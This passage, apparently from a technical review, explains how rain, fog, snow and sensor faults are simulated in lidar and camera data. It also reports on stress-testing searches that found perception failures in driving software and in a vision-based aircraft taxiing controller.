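Here *D* is the diameter of a drop and *N*(*D*) is the number of drops per cubic metre at that diameter. LISA takes *N*(*D*) from the Marshall–Palmer distribution, in which the number of drops decreases exponentially with diameter and the rain rate determines how steeply. The extinction efficiency *Q*(*D*) is the ratio of the light a drop removes to the light that hits its cross-section. LISA calculates it with Mie theory, which describes exactly how a sphere scatters light.

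LISA then goes through the recorded point cloud and repeats these steps for every point:

1. It calculates the volume of the beam between the sensor and the surface. A beam that spreads by 3 milliradians is 15 centimetres wide at 50 metres, and this cone has a volume of about 0.29 cubic metres.
2. It multiplies the volume by the density of larger drops. The result is rarely a whole number, so LISA rounds it up or down at random.
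3. It draws a diameter and a distance for each drop. The beam is wider farther out and contains more drops there, so the distance is *R* × *u*^(1/3), where *u* is a random number between 0 and 1. (Kilic and colleagues print the exponent as −1/3, which would put every drop behind the surface.)
4. It calculates the power each drop returns, using the formula for surfaces multiplied by the share of the beam's cross-section that the drop fills. It keeps only the strongest drop.
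5. It compares this drop with the surface and with the detection threshold.

The comparison decides what happens to the point:

- If the surface and the strongest drop are both below the threshold, LISA deletes the point.
- If the drop returns more power than the surface, LISA moves the point to the drop's distance. The point cloud gains a false point in empty air, and the real surface loses one.
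- Otherwise the point stays on the surface, with a lower reflectivity and a random error in its range.

A drop returns more light than a car only if it is very close to the sensor. At 2 metres, a drop 2 millimetres wide, with water's reflectivity of about 0.02, returns almost four times as much power as a surface with a reflectivity of 0.5 at 50 metres. At 5 metres, the drop returns less than a tenth as much as the surface and falls below the threshold. The power returned by the drop falls with the fourth power of distance because the returned light spreads out and the drop fills a smaller share of the widening beam. The chance that a given drop in a 50-metre beam lies in the first 2 metres is (2/50)³, or about 1 in 16,000.

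The range error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of Δ*R*/√(2 × SNR), where Δ*R* is the sensor's range accuracy, here 9 centimetres, and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. If the noise equals the detection threshold, the standard deviation for the surface at 50 metres is 3.6 centimetres in clear air and 4.1 centimetres in the rain. It cannot exceed 6.4 centimetres for any point the sensor still detects. Noise this small is very unlikely to cause the 2-metre position error that Delecki and colleagues counted as a failure, unless it disrupts the detector. Kilic and colleagues concluded from their detector tests that missing points contribute most to missed detections.

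Once the rain rate is fixed, chance doesn't affect whether a surface's own return reaches the threshold. A dark, distant surface loses its points in every sweep, whatever the random seed. The seed changes only the raindrops and the range errors. In Delecki and colleagues' test on a single car, by contrast, every point was equally likely to disappear.

Delecki and colleagues tested all 123 scenes using LISA with rain rates of 5, 10 and 15 millimetres an hour in one configuration and 20, 30 and 40 in another. At 40 millimetres an hour, a surface 50 metres away still returns about 70 per cent of the power it would return in clear air.

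LISA simulates snow in much the same way as rain. For fog it uses a shorter procedure that ignores individual droplets, because they are small and densely packed. This procedure either removes a point or keeps it on its surface with some range noise, and never turns it into a false point in the air.

### Fog as a second target

Fog produces false points in practice. Each droplet reflects little light, but together the droplets along a beam can return more than a distant car does. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) therefore models fog as a second target. The car is a hard target, which reflects the pulse at one distance, while the fog is a soft target, which reflects a little of it at every distance up to the car.

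The hard return is simply the recorded intensity multiplied by exp(−2*αR*₀), where *R*₀ is the distance to the car. For the soft return, fog at distance *r* contributes in proportion to

*β* *ξ*(*r*) exp(−2*αr*) / *r*².

The backscattering coefficient *β* measures how much light the fog scatters back towards the sensor. The factor *ξ*(*r*) accounts for the laser and the receiver sitting side by side. Immediately in front of the sensor, the laser beam is outside the receiver's field of view, so *ξ* is 0. It rises to 1 within about 2 metres, where the beam and the field of view fully overlap.

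A pulse also has length, so the receiver adds up light from a stretch of fog. Hahner and colleagues assume a pulse width of 20 nanoseconds, which spreads each echo over 6 metres of range. They calculate the combined soft return every 10 centimetres and find its peak, which lies close to the sensor because distance and attenuation weaken the light from farther away.

If the peak is stronger than the hard return, the program moves the point to the distance of the peak. Otherwise the point keeps its position and only loses intensity. The program also multiplies the distance of each false point by a random factor between one half and two, so that the false points don't all lie on a circle around the sensor.

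This explains why open space fills with false points. In fog with *α* = 0.06 per metre, the hard return from a surface at 50 metres is about 3,000 times weaker than from the same surface at 10 metres. Distance accounts for a factor of 25 and attenuation for a factor of about 120. The peak of the soft return is almost the same in both cases because it comes from fog near the sensor. The lidar therefore detects the nearby surface but records a false point from the fog in place of the distant one. Hahner and colleagues show a real recording from a foggy road with a hill on the left and open country behind a guard rail on the right. The false points appear only on the right.

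Their procedure changes existing points but never adds or deletes any. A beam that hit nothing in the clear-weather recording, such as one aimed at the sky, still produces no point in the simulated fog, although real fog could return a signal.

### Snowflakes and wet roads

*LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2022) models each snowflake as an opaque sphere. For every lidar line, the program places these spheres at random around the sensor, without overlap. The snowfall rate, typically up to 2.5 millimetres an hour, controls their number and sizes.

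Each flake blocks part of the beam and reflects that part back. In a beam that spreads by 3 milliradians, a flake 5 millimetres wide blocks more than half the beam's width at 3 metres but only about 6 per cent at 30 metres. The program adds the echoes of all the flakes to the weakened echo of the target. A 10-nanosecond pulse spreads each echo over about 3 metres of range, so echoes from flakes close together can merge into one peak. The highest peak becomes the lidar point, so if snow produces that peak, the target gets no point.

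This model treats the air between flakes as clear, so a beam that misses every flake returns an unchanged point. LISA's snow instead weakens every point according to its distance. LISA also randomly draws new particles for each point, whereas the snow model draws one set of flakes per lidar line, so a large flake near the sensor can affect several neighbouring beams. This makes a cluster of missing points on one side of a car more likely than it would be with independent draws.

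Snowfall often leaves the road wet, and a thin layer of water reflects more of the laser light away from the sensor. Hahner and colleagues calculate this loss from how light refracts and reflects in the water layer, and blend the dry and wet values according to the water's depth. In the recordings they studied, wetness was the main reason points on the road surface disappeared.

### Faults in the lidar

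*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lists eight types of lidar fault. Four originate in the sensor: a tilted housing, a displaced housing, laser beams that fail with age, and noise from a faulty circuit. The other four come from the surroundings: electromagnetic interference, pulses from other vehicles' lidars, dirt or precipitation on the cover, and strong light that occupies the detectors.

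Rotating the whole point cloud simulates a tilted lidar housing. A rotation of 1 degree moves a point at 50 metres by 87 centimetres. The points on a car move together and keep its shape, so a detector may recognise the car with full confidence but report it in the wrong place. Rain instead removes some of the points, which makes the shape less complete, and leaves the rest almost where they were.

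Yan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Models*, use fixed levels of severity. In one test they scatter extra points evenly through the scene, adding 0.1, 5 or 50 per cent of the original number. In another they shift 20 per cent of the points by random amounts, with a standard deviation of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. They also reduce the lidar to 32 or 16 beams, in some cases with only half the points in each beam. They intended this to imitate cheaper sensors, but it would simulate failed beams equally well.

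Kilic and colleagues criticise an earlier fog model for placing false lidar points uniformly, because drops close to the sensor are far more likely to return a detectable signal. Uniform placement can put false points in the middle of the road 40 metres ahead, which could mislead a detector in ways that rain rarely does.

### Fog in a camera image

A camera emits no light of its own, so the light from an object crosses the fog only once. Fog also scatters daylight into the camera, which gives distant objects their pale appearance. Koschmieder's law combines the two effects for each pixel *x*:

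*I*(*x*) = *J*(*x*) *t*(*x*) + *A* (1 − *t*(*x*)), where *t*(*x*) = exp(−*β* *d*(*x*)).

*J* is the brightness in the clear image, *d* is the distance to the object, and *A* is the atmospheric light, the brightness of the fog itself. *β* is the extinction coefficient, written as *α* in the lidar models. The transmission *t* is the share of the object's own light that reaches the camera.

For example, a dark car and a bright road sign, both 50 metres away, might have brightness values of 0.2 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the extinction coefficient is 0.06 per metre, *t* is about 5 per cent. With an atmospheric light of 0.75, the car's brightness becomes about 0.72 and the sign's about 0.75. Their contrast falls from 0.6 to 0.03, or about 8 of the 256 levels in an ordinary image.

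The formula needs a distance for every pixel. A simulator can provide this exactly, but a real camera image contains no distances. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, compared two ways to obtain them. One program fills the gaps between lidar points, and another, Depth Pro, estimates distance from the image alone. The first was more accurate within the lidar's range, with a typical error of 1.9 metres against 3.9 metres. But in their example it placed the sky 40 to 50 metres away, so the sky would have stayed far too clear in the simulated fog. They chose Depth Pro, which puts the sky more than 2 kilometres away. Its larger error matters little, because in fog with a visibility of 150 metres, an error of 3.9 metres at a distance of 50 metres changes the transmission only from 37 to 34 per cent.

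Mohamed and Huang sample the atmospheric light for their simulated fog from pixels more than a kilometre away, which are usually sky. A clear sky would tint the fog blue, so they use only the brightness of the sample and apply the same value to red, green and blue. They limit that value to a range they derived from over 2,000 real images of daytime fog.

Some methods ignore distance. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick, 2025) includes a quick fog method that fades the colours and places 2,000 soft, semi-transparent spots at random over the image. This treats cars at 10 metres and 100 metres the same way, so it cannot reproduce how fog hides distant objects first.

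### Rain, glare and faults in the camera

Shapiro and colleagues add falling rain to camera images by drawing up to three groups of 100 to 500 short, semi-transparent lines, all at similar angles. They add small blurred spots for drops on the windscreen, then darken the image, fade its colours and blur it. For snow, they brighten light areas to resemble settled snow and add a texture of flakes.

Tian and colleagues give an equation for water on the lens. A mask *L* has the value 1 where a streak covers the image and 0 elsewhere, and each streak has a random position, length and angle. Where the mask is 1, the new pixel value is

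*t* × *I* + (1 − *t*) × *N*,

where *I* is the original value, *t* is the streak's transparency and *N* is random noise that stands for distortion by refraction. The noise is centred on zero, so a streak with a transparency of 0.6 leaves 60 per cent of the original brightness on average.

A falling raindrop crosses the image within a frame or two, but a drop on the lens can cover a distant car long enough for the tracker to delete the car's track. A model that draws new rain streaks for every frame will rarely make the detector miss the car for that many frames in a row.

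*Robustness Requirement Coverage* sorts camera disturbances by what they change.

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) builds on a list of thirty such factors and classifies each one by whether it changes the brightness of pixels, their position, or both. It also grades the factors by their effect on perception. A scratched lens, for example, may be visually insignificant, tolerable, or bad enough to impair object detection.

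Most common faults alter brightness, and simple arithmetic is enough to simulate them:

- Glare and overexposure multiply the brightness and cut it off at the maximum. If the exposure doubles, values of 0.6 and 0.9 both become 1, and no later correction can separate them again.
- Underexposure divides the brightness. The differences survive but shrink, so noise hides them more easily.
- Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. This does little to a nearby lorry but can merge a distant pedestrian with the background.
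- Electronic noise adds a random number to each pixel, usually from a normal distribution.
- A dead pixel has the value 0 in every frame.

A knock to the camera changes where objects appear in the image. Tian and colleagues include a deflected camera and a displaced camera among their sixteen camera faults, along with a cracked lens, dust, ice, mist and a shift in colour at sunset.

### Weather settings and generated images

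A driving simulator can also render the weather itself. In CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, a tester sets numbers for cloud, fog density, precipitation, puddles, wind and the height of the sun. Shapiro and colleagues recorded traffic in clear conditions and replayed the same movements in fog, rain and at night. For rain, they drew the precipitation setting from 60 to 100 and the setting for water on the ground from 50 to 90. These values are on CARLA's own scale, so they do not convert directly to millimetres per hour.

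CARLA had no built-in snow, and Shapiro and colleagues found its images not realistic enough. They passed the images through a diffusion model with instructions such as "snowy scene, lots of snowflakes blowing". The model produced convincing snow and wet roads but sometimes distorted or invented objects, so they blended its output with the original image, giving the generated image a weight of 90 per cent for buildings and sky but only 10 per cent for cars and traffic lights.

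This problem is more serious in a stress test than in training data. If a generated image no longer shows a car clearly and the detector misses it, the cause may be the image generator rather than the snow. Blending reduces this risk but leaves the cars almost free of simulated weather.

### One fog for both sensors

Many vehicles combine lidar and camera data. If a tester disturbs the two separately, a search could pair dense fog in the images with clear air in the point cloud, which real fog would never produce. Separate disturbances would also underestimate how often fog affects both sensors. If dense fog occurs in 1 scene in 100, two independent draws would give fog in both sensors a probability of 1 in 10,000.

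The solution is to derive the camera and lidar disturbances from the same visibility, *V*. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which transmission falls to 5 per cent. Solving exp(−*αV*) = 0.05 gives an extinction coefficient *α* of ln 20 / *V*, or about 3/*V*. This coefficient is used in Koschmieder's law for the camera and to calculate the hard and soft returns for the lidar.

Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, used this approach for 666 simulated scenes of 20 seconds each. Every scene exists in a clear version and at three fog densities, with identical traffic. For an object at 50 metres, their settings have these effects:

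| Visibility | *α* per metre | Object's light that reaches the camera | Lidar power compared with clear air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 0.018 | 41% | 17% |
| 100 m | 0.03 | 22% | 5% |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 5% | 0.25% |

The lidar value is the square of the camera value because the laser light crosses the fog twice. The camera also has to distinguish the object from scattered daylight, so this does not make lidar the weaker sensor in fog. In the densest fog, Panwar and colleagues' lidar returned almost nothing from beyond 36 metres.

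The radar data was left unchanged. The radar's wavelength is about 4 millimetres, far larger than a fog droplet, so fog barely weakens its signal. Degrading the lidar, camera and radar equally would hide radar's advantage in fog, which is the main reason for fitting one.

Mohamed and Huang applied the same principle to real recordings from the Waymo Open Dataset. Their program, Clear2Fog, takes a visibility value and calculates the camera fog with Koschmieder's law and the lidar fog with the 2021 model by Hahner and colleagues. It sets the lidar's backscattering coefficient to 0.046 divided by the visibility, so thicker fog both weakens the car's return and strengthens the false return.

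Both programs assume that the fog is equally dense throughout the scene. To simulate drifting patches, a tester would have to calculate the extinction along each line of sight and use the same patches for both sensors. Similarly, Tian and colleagues combine camera and lidar faults only if they share a cause, such as strong light that overexposes the camera and blinds some of the lidar's detectors.

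### Which models supply a likelihood

Most of these models supply altered data but no probabilities, because their developers wanted to train detectors or compare their accuracy.

| Disturbance model | What chance decides | Likelihood available to the search |
|---|---|---|
| Point removal on one car (Delecki and colleagues) | Which points disappear | Exact probability |
| LISA, original version | Drops and range errors | None returned |
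| LISA, modified by Delecki and colleagues | Drops and range errors | Log-likelihood of each draw |
| Lidar fog (Hahner and colleagues) | Distances of false points | None returned |
| Lidar snow (Hahner and colleagues) | Positions and sizes of flakes | None returned |
| Camera fog (Koschmieder's law) | Nothing, once the fog density is set | None |
| CARLA settings (Shapiro and colleagues) | Each setting, evenly within a range | The same for every setting in the range |
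| Sensor faults (Tian and colleagues) | Starting values of the fault parameters | None used |

A tester could add a likelihood to some of these models. The snow model already draws its flakes from known distributions, so a modified program could report the probability density of each draw, as Delecki and colleagues' version of LISA does. In the lidar fog model, the only random number is the exponent that shifts each false point, and all its values are equally likely. A likelihood based on it could not distinguish a typical pattern of false points from an unusual one. Simulator settings drawn from uniform distributions have the same weakness. The search can still find failures, but it cannot rank them by likelihood.

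Tian and colleagues use a genetic algorithm to search for the fault parameters that most increase the risk of a collision and push the vehicle furthest off its normal path. This search does not need a likelihood, so their method is a form of falsification.

Even a model that reports the likelihood of its draws may not report how common the weather is. LISA takes the rain rate as an input, so its random draws describe what happens in rain of 30 millimetres an hour, but not how often it rains that hard. If the solver can choose the rate, the score needs both parts:

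log *p*(rate) + log *p*(draws, given the rate).

Kilic and colleagues drew rain rates from an exponential distribution, in which heavier rain is rarer, and a tester could use a similar distribution based on local weather records. But the first term may have little influence. If light rain is 20 times as common as heavy rain, the difference in log-likelihood is 3.0. In the example with 60 lidar points, each lost point lowered the log-likelihood by 2.2, so the choice between light and heavy rain would matter about as much as losing one or two points on a single car.

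Weather also lasts longer than a frame. Fog stays the same throughout a FogDrive scene of about 200 frames, so its probability should enter the score only once. If fog that occurs in 1 scene in 100 were counted in every frame, it would lower the log-likelihood by about 920 instead of 4.6, and the search would avoid ordinary fog because it would be scored as almost impossible.

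## What failures has the search found in lidar and camera perception?

Two studies have applied adaptive stress testing to raw sensor data and reported the failures in detail. Delecki and colleagues searched for rain that makes lidar software lose or misjudge other vehicles. Julian and colleagues searched for changes to camera images that cause an aircraft to steer off a taxiway. Each study was the first of its kind, and few later studies have tested newer software this way.

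### Fifteen lidar points

Delecki and colleagues tested three programs that were common baselines on nuScenes: PointPillars for detection, AB3DMOT (by Weng and colleagues) for tracking and CoverNet for prediction.

The first experiment used one hand-picked car, which was turning left and gradually leaving the lidar's view. The search could only remove lidar points inside that car's box, and each point had a 10 per cent chance of disappearing. On the undisturbed recording, the software tracked the car and predicted its path well.

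At first, the search removed points in every sweep, but over time it settled on sequences with fewer removals. The best one removed nothing until the third sweep, when it removed 15 points from the front of the car. PointPillars still detected the car but got its heading wrong by almost 180 degrees, and CoverNet then predicted that the car would drive in the opposite direction.

For comparison, Delecki and colleagues ran an adversarial attack called Iterative Salience Occlusion. It uses the detector's internal values to find the points that contribute most to recognising an object, and removes them until the detector makes a mistake. The attack removed 112 points, some from every sweep, and PointPillars never detected the car. Without detections there was no track, so CoverNet could not make a prediction for the car.

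Each lost point lowers a sequence's log-likelihood by 2.2, which puts the attack's sequence about 213 below the one found by the search. The attack hides the car, while the search leaves it visible but apparently driving the wrong way, so a count of missed detections would not include the search's failure. The comparison covers only one hand-picked car, and removing points at random does not model rain.

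### Simulated rain in 123 scenes

The second experiment used the modified version of LISA on all 123 scenes, which came from the nuScenes validation set to avoid testing the software on data it had learned from. Each scene had its own search of up to 2,000 iterations. The search chose the rain rate, from 20 to 40 millimetres an hour in the heavy-rain configuration and from 5 to 15 in the lighter one.

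Random sampling ran for the same number of iterations and returned the most likely failure it found. The point-removal attack added no rain and could remove points only from inside other vehicles' boxes, in at most 100 rounds per sweep.

A lost track or a position error above 2 metres still counted as a failure. The rule for predictions was more lenient than in the single-car test, which had judged only CoverNet's most likely path. Now a prediction failed only if the five most confident paths all ended more than 15 metres from the car's true position. The search also ignored errors the software made without rain.

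| Method | Scenes with a failure | Points removed from the affected vehicle | Points moved or removed in the whole cloud | Observations up to the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided search, heavy rain | 51.2% | 0.041% | 4.10% | 7.5 |
| Random sampling, heavy rain | 25.1% | 0.047% | 3.94% | 12.2 |
| Guided search, lighter rain | 31.7% | 0.027% | 4.00% | 8.6 |
| Random sampling, lighter rain | 22.1% | 0.031% | 3.54% | 13.9 |
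| Point-removal attack, no rain | 69.1% | 8.1% | 0.11% | 5.8 |
| Guided search, lighter rain, prediction failures only | 29.3% | 0.077% | 3.41% | 9.5 |
| Random sampling, lighter rain, prediction failures only | 21.9% | 0.052% | 3.19% | 16.5 |

The first column of percentages gives the share of scenes in which a method found at least one failure. The share of rainy drives on which the software fails could be far smaller. If 2,000 random runs of a scene produce no failure, the failure rate in that scene is probably below 1 in 670.

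In heavy rain, the guided search found failures in about 63 scenes and random sampling in about 31. Delecki and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures. If we treat the two methods' results as independent samples, the gap is 4.4 standard errors in heavy rain, 1.7 in lighter rain and 1.3 for prediction failures, so the guided search has a clear advantage only in heavy rain. Both methods used the same scenes, so a scene-by-scene comparison would be more sensitive.

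The guided search took an average of 90 minutes per scene, compared with 60 for random sampling and 200 for the attack. In 90 minutes, random sampling could have completed about 3,000 runs instead of 2,000. The extra runs probably would not have doubled the number of failures it found in heavy rain, but they might have narrowed the smaller gaps between it and the guided search. A guided search of all 123 scenes takes nearly eight days on the study's desktop computer, which had one GeForce GTX 1080 Ti graphics card.

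Delecki and colleagues conclude that their guided search finds failures with smaller disturbances than the baselines. It did remove fewer points from the affected vehicle than the attack did. Compared with random sampling, however, the differences in heavy and lighter rain are within the standard errors, and for prediction failures the guided search removed more points. The guided search clearly found failures sooner than random sampling, after 7.5 observations of the vehicle in heavy rain compared with 12.2. Earlier failures tend to have higher log-likelihoods, and the published histogram for prediction failures does show higher values for the guided search.

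The reported share of points removed from the vehicle is surprisingly small. At 0.041 per cent, a car with 500 lidar points would lose about one point every five sweeps. Missing points could then hardly explain the failures, which would have to come from LISA's range errors or from false points in the air. That would conflict with the detector tests by Kilic and colleagues, in which missing points mattered most. Alternatively, the values for rain may be fractions mislabelled as percentages, in which case the car lost about 4 per cent of its points, half as many as in the attack. Rerunning the failure sequences with only one of LISA's effects switched on at a time would show which one matters.

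When the search counted both tracking and prediction failures, all the failures it found were in tracking. CoverNet can predict a vehicle's path only if the vehicle has a track, and the disturbed detections broke the track before a prediction could go wrong. Delecki and colleagues therefore ran the search again and counted only prediction failures. Both methods that used rain found some, but the attack found none.

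In one of these prediction failures, the recording car is waiting at a traffic light when the vehicle to its left starts driving straight ahead. In the simulated rain, that vehicle appears to turn right, into the recording car's lane. Delecki and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car might brake hard for no reason in response. A recorded replay cannot confirm this or produce a collision.

### Using a verification tool to choose the pixels

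Julian and colleagues tested a controller that does act on what it sees. It steers a Cessna 208B along a taxiway at 5 metres per second in X-Plane 11, a photorealistic flight simulator. A camera on the right wing supplies the images. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, *d*, and its heading relative to the taxiway, *θ*. The rudder command is then

*r* = 0.015*d* + 0.008*θ*.

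Before the network receives an image, a program crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose and divides the rest into 128 blocks. It replaces each block with the average of its 16 brightest pixels. It then shifts the brightness of the whole image to an average of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which helps the network handle changes in daylight.

The controller performed well in ordinary conditions. Julian and colleagues ran 400 simulations with four types of cloud cover, starting the aircraft up to 5 metres from the centreline and up to 20 degrees off course. After 20 seconds, it was 0.29 metres from the centreline on average and never more than about 1 metre away. These runs showed no sign of failure, which was defined as a distance of more than 10 metres from the centreline.

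Even if each of the 128 pixels could only become lighter or darker by a fixed amount, a single image could be changed in about 3 × 10³⁸ ways. To choose among these changes, Julian and colleagues used Marabou, a verification tool that determines whether changing each pixel by at most *δ* can change the rudder command by at least *ε*. Marabou either returns an image that causes such a change or proves that none exists.

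The test needs the most harmful image, so it has to find the largest *ε* for which the answer is yes. At every time step, it works as follows:

1. The solver picks a limit *δ* and a direction, left or right.
2. Ten copies of Marabou run in parallel, each with a different *ε* between a value known to be possible and one known to be impossible.
3. The largest *ε* with the answer yes and the smallest with the answer no become the new ends of the range. Each round shrinks the range to an eleventh of its size.
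4. When the range is no wider than 0.003, the controller receives the most harmful image found, and the simulator moves the aircraft forward by one second.

With this method, the controller is no longer a complete black box, because Marabou needs the network's structure and weights. The flight simulator can still be treated as a black box. Marabou also works faster on small networks, and Julian and colleagues deliberately built theirs with only 32 nonlinear units. The random-seed approach in the lidar study requires no access to the detector's weights and places no limit on its size.

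### How the aircraft left the taxiway

In the simplest version of the test, the solver had two choices at each step: the full pixel change to the left or to the right. Other versions also offered weaker changes. Monte Carlo tree search gave these results:

| Largest pixel change | Choices per step | Steps to failure | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 2 | No failure | – |
| 0.027 | 2 | No failure | – |
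| 0.028 | 2 | 26 | −125.8 |
| 0.029 | 2 | 24 | −123.0 |
| 0.035 | 2 | 21 | −147.9 |
| 0.040 | 2 | 11 | −98.1 |
| 0.035 | 3 | 35 | −215.9 |
| 0.035 | 4 | 35 | −213.9 |
| 0.035 | 6 | 46 | −249.5 |

The first failure appears at a limit of 0.028, or about 7 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image. At a limit of 0.020, the aircraft always stays within 5 metres of the centreline.

At 0.040, the disturbances can push the aircraft to the left until it leaves the taxiway. At 0.035, a constant push is too weak, but the search found that the aircraft still leaves the taxiway if the disturbances turn it to the right and then sharply to the left. With six choices per step, the aircraft swings back and forth across the centreline until it has enough momentum to leave. Tests of single images could not have found this failure because it depends on a sequence of disturbances.

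The log-likelihoods are less convincing. They are consistent with a disturbance model in which the pixel limit has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the failure at 0.028 requires 26 consecutive disturbances of 2.8 standard deviations each. The failure at 0.040 uses even larger disturbances but has the highest log-likelihood in the table because it takes only 11 steps.

The searches with three, four and six choices also missed the most likely failure available to them. Their options always included the full change of 0.035 in both directions, so they could have found the 21-step sequence that scored −147.9, but the sequences they returned scored −213.9 or lower. Julian and colleagues explain that the weaker options make failures harder to find because the search spends time on disturbances that rarely lead to one.

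Deep Q-learning worked better with many choices. With six choices, it found a failure that scored −166.7, but with two it reached only −197.2. It took 24 to 36 hours, while tree search took 1 to 6 hours.

To find out whether Marabou was necessary, Julian and colleagues replaced it with a random search. At each step, the program tried 5,000 sets of random changes to the 128 pixels and kept the set that altered the rudder command most, which took about as long as the Marabou queries. With a limit of 0.035, the aircraft stayed within 5 metres of the centreline. Random changes to the pixels largely cancel one another out, whereas Marabou finds changes that all push the rudder command the same way.

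In the images along the failure sequence, the disturbances darkened the lines at the edges of the taxiway until they were hard to see. The disturbances also had an unusually strong effect at 14 and 15 seconds, when the aircraft was crossing the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. Julian and colleagues suspected that the network was easier to mislead in such gaps, and replayed the policy from different starting points along the taxiway. The aircraft reached the edge when it crossed the centreline in a gap and stayed on the taxiway otherwise.

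This follow-up used a list of pixel changes to identify a weakness that an engineer can investigate, though only for one simulated taxiway. Delecki and colleagues did not report an equivalent check for lidar, such as whether the car's heading would also flip if the car were slightly farther away or lost a different 15 points.

*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) later studied the same taxiing problem, also in X-Plane, but searched for simulator images that lead the aircraft to failure instead of adding small changes to the pixels. A follow-up, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), found a view that leads to failure by day but not at night, when the runway lights help the network estimate the aircraft's position. It also found that a large error in the estimated position is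 a poor predictor of which images lead to failure. This is a reason for caution about the lidar results, which rest entirely on errors in the software's estimates.

### Later tests of newer systems

Delecki and colleagues named end-to-end systems as an important next target. These systems use one network, trained as a whole, instead of separate programs for detection, tracking and prediction. Running the same search on both designs could show which performs better in rain. Four years later, no one appears to have published such a comparison, or an adaptive stress test of a newer lidar detector on raw point clouds.

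The method has instead spread to other uses. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) mentions its use on electric ferries and planners based on language models. Recent searches for driving failures often skip the sensors and change the perceived state, as Warner and colleagues did. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) does the same because its simple motorway simulator has no perception software.

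In the most similar recent work, Tian and colleagues used a genetic search that alters raw images and point clouds. They tested Apollo, Baidu's driving system, which combines camera and lidar data. Their program, FADE, runs each scenario with and without a sensor fault and counts a violation only if the run without the fault was safe. A violation can be a collision, blocking another road user, speeding, running a red light or failing to reach the destination.

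In 100 scenarios per fault, averaged over ten repetitions, a tilted lidar caused 95 violations and a tilted camera caused 0.6. Rain, snow or dirt on the lidar's cover caused 85.8. On the camera lens, snow caused 22.6, raindrops 10.2 and mist 0.2. Apollo evidently depends far more on its lidar than on its cameras. Rain on both sensors caused only 38.7 violations, fewer than half as many as contamination of the lidar alone. This is hard to explain. Tian and colleagues argue that each sensor can fill in what the other misses, but a second faulty sensor should not make the first fault less harmful. The lidar fault may not have been equally severe in the two tests.

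FADE found more violations than random sampling with the same number of fault settings, which agrees with the advantage of guided search in the lidar study. The disturbance model also affected the results, as violations fell from 38.7 to 25.8 when Tian and colleagues kept the same search and scenarios but used a rain model from an earlier benchmark. FADE searches for the settings of a fault, not a step-by-step sequence. It also doesn't use likelihoods, so it can show that Apollo fails with a tilted lidar, but not whether such a tilt is likely.

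Tests of end-to-end systems mostly use fixed levels of disturbance. In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) added fog, rain, snow, motion blur and brightness changes, each at three levels of severity, to recorded nuScenes scenes. Each disturbance covered 250 scenes and 5,689 frames. They compared UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end models that received only camera images in this test, with systems that plan the route using a vision-language model. The language-based systems were more robust to most of the disturbances, but Liao and colleagues still consider them not robust enough.

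*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested six end-to-end models under fog, snow and changes in brightness, and found that snow degraded performance most. Its remedy, which adjusts a model while it is running, recovered 57.6 per cent of the lost accuracy in the planned path under the most severe fog, but reversed only 23.3 per cent of the increase in collisions. For snow, the figures were 26.0 and 19.9 per cent. Testing at fixed severity levels makes models easy to compare, but it cannot show whether a milder disturbance at the wrong moment would also cause a failure.

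Newer lidar tests have similar limits. *Hi-ALPS* (2025) shifts and adds points on individual objects to compare six detectors. *ATLAS* (2026) removes a chosen object's points over several consecutive frames, which is more relevant to a tracker, but its removal schedule does not respond to the tracker's output. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) provides 94 ready-made faults for cameras, lidars and radars, including bursts that last several frames. A search could use these faults as disturbances if someone assigned them probabilities.

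A search on an end-to-end model would also benefit from closed-loop simulation, and suitable simulators now exist. *AETHER* (2026) generates matching camera images and lidar sweeps as UniAD drives. In one episode, the car started 3 metres off the recorded route, returned to it and then left the road in a bend. In another, it hit a bus at night. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) made UniAD and VAD fail by changing how surrounding vehicles behaved. None of these failures came from a search over weather or sensor noise.

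Computing time may be one reason such searches are rare. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) measured how long 72 camera and lidar disturbances take to run on a test car's computer. Two detailed snow models took about 22 and 36 seconds per point cloud. At 36 seconds, a search with 2,000 runs of ten sweeps each would take more than eight days for a single scene. The rain searches by Delecki and colleagues averaged under 3 seconds for each of their 2,000 iterations.

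Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore wrote faster approximations and applied them to live sensor data while a Volkswagen Passat drove itself along a city street at 20 kilometres per hour. They started at the highest severity and worked down rather than searching for failures. The lidar software grouped points by their distance from one another instead of using a trained detector. On a recording, it kept an average of 91 per cent of its detections in the simplified rain, but on the road the car failed at all three severity levels. During the drives, parked cars vanished from the software's output and reappeared a few frames later.

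## When does a perception error lead to a collision?

A brief disappearance like those in Lambertenghi and colleagues' road test can have no effect or lead to a crash. The outcome depends on the error's duration and direction, the time left to brake, and whether the planner or another sensor compensates.

### How long can a car stay missing?

Engineers use surrogate safety measures to describe how close a run came to a collision. The time to collision is the gap between two vehicles, *d*, divided by their closing speed, *v*. The required deceleration, *v*²/(2*d*), is the constant braking that would bring the closing speed to zero just before contact.

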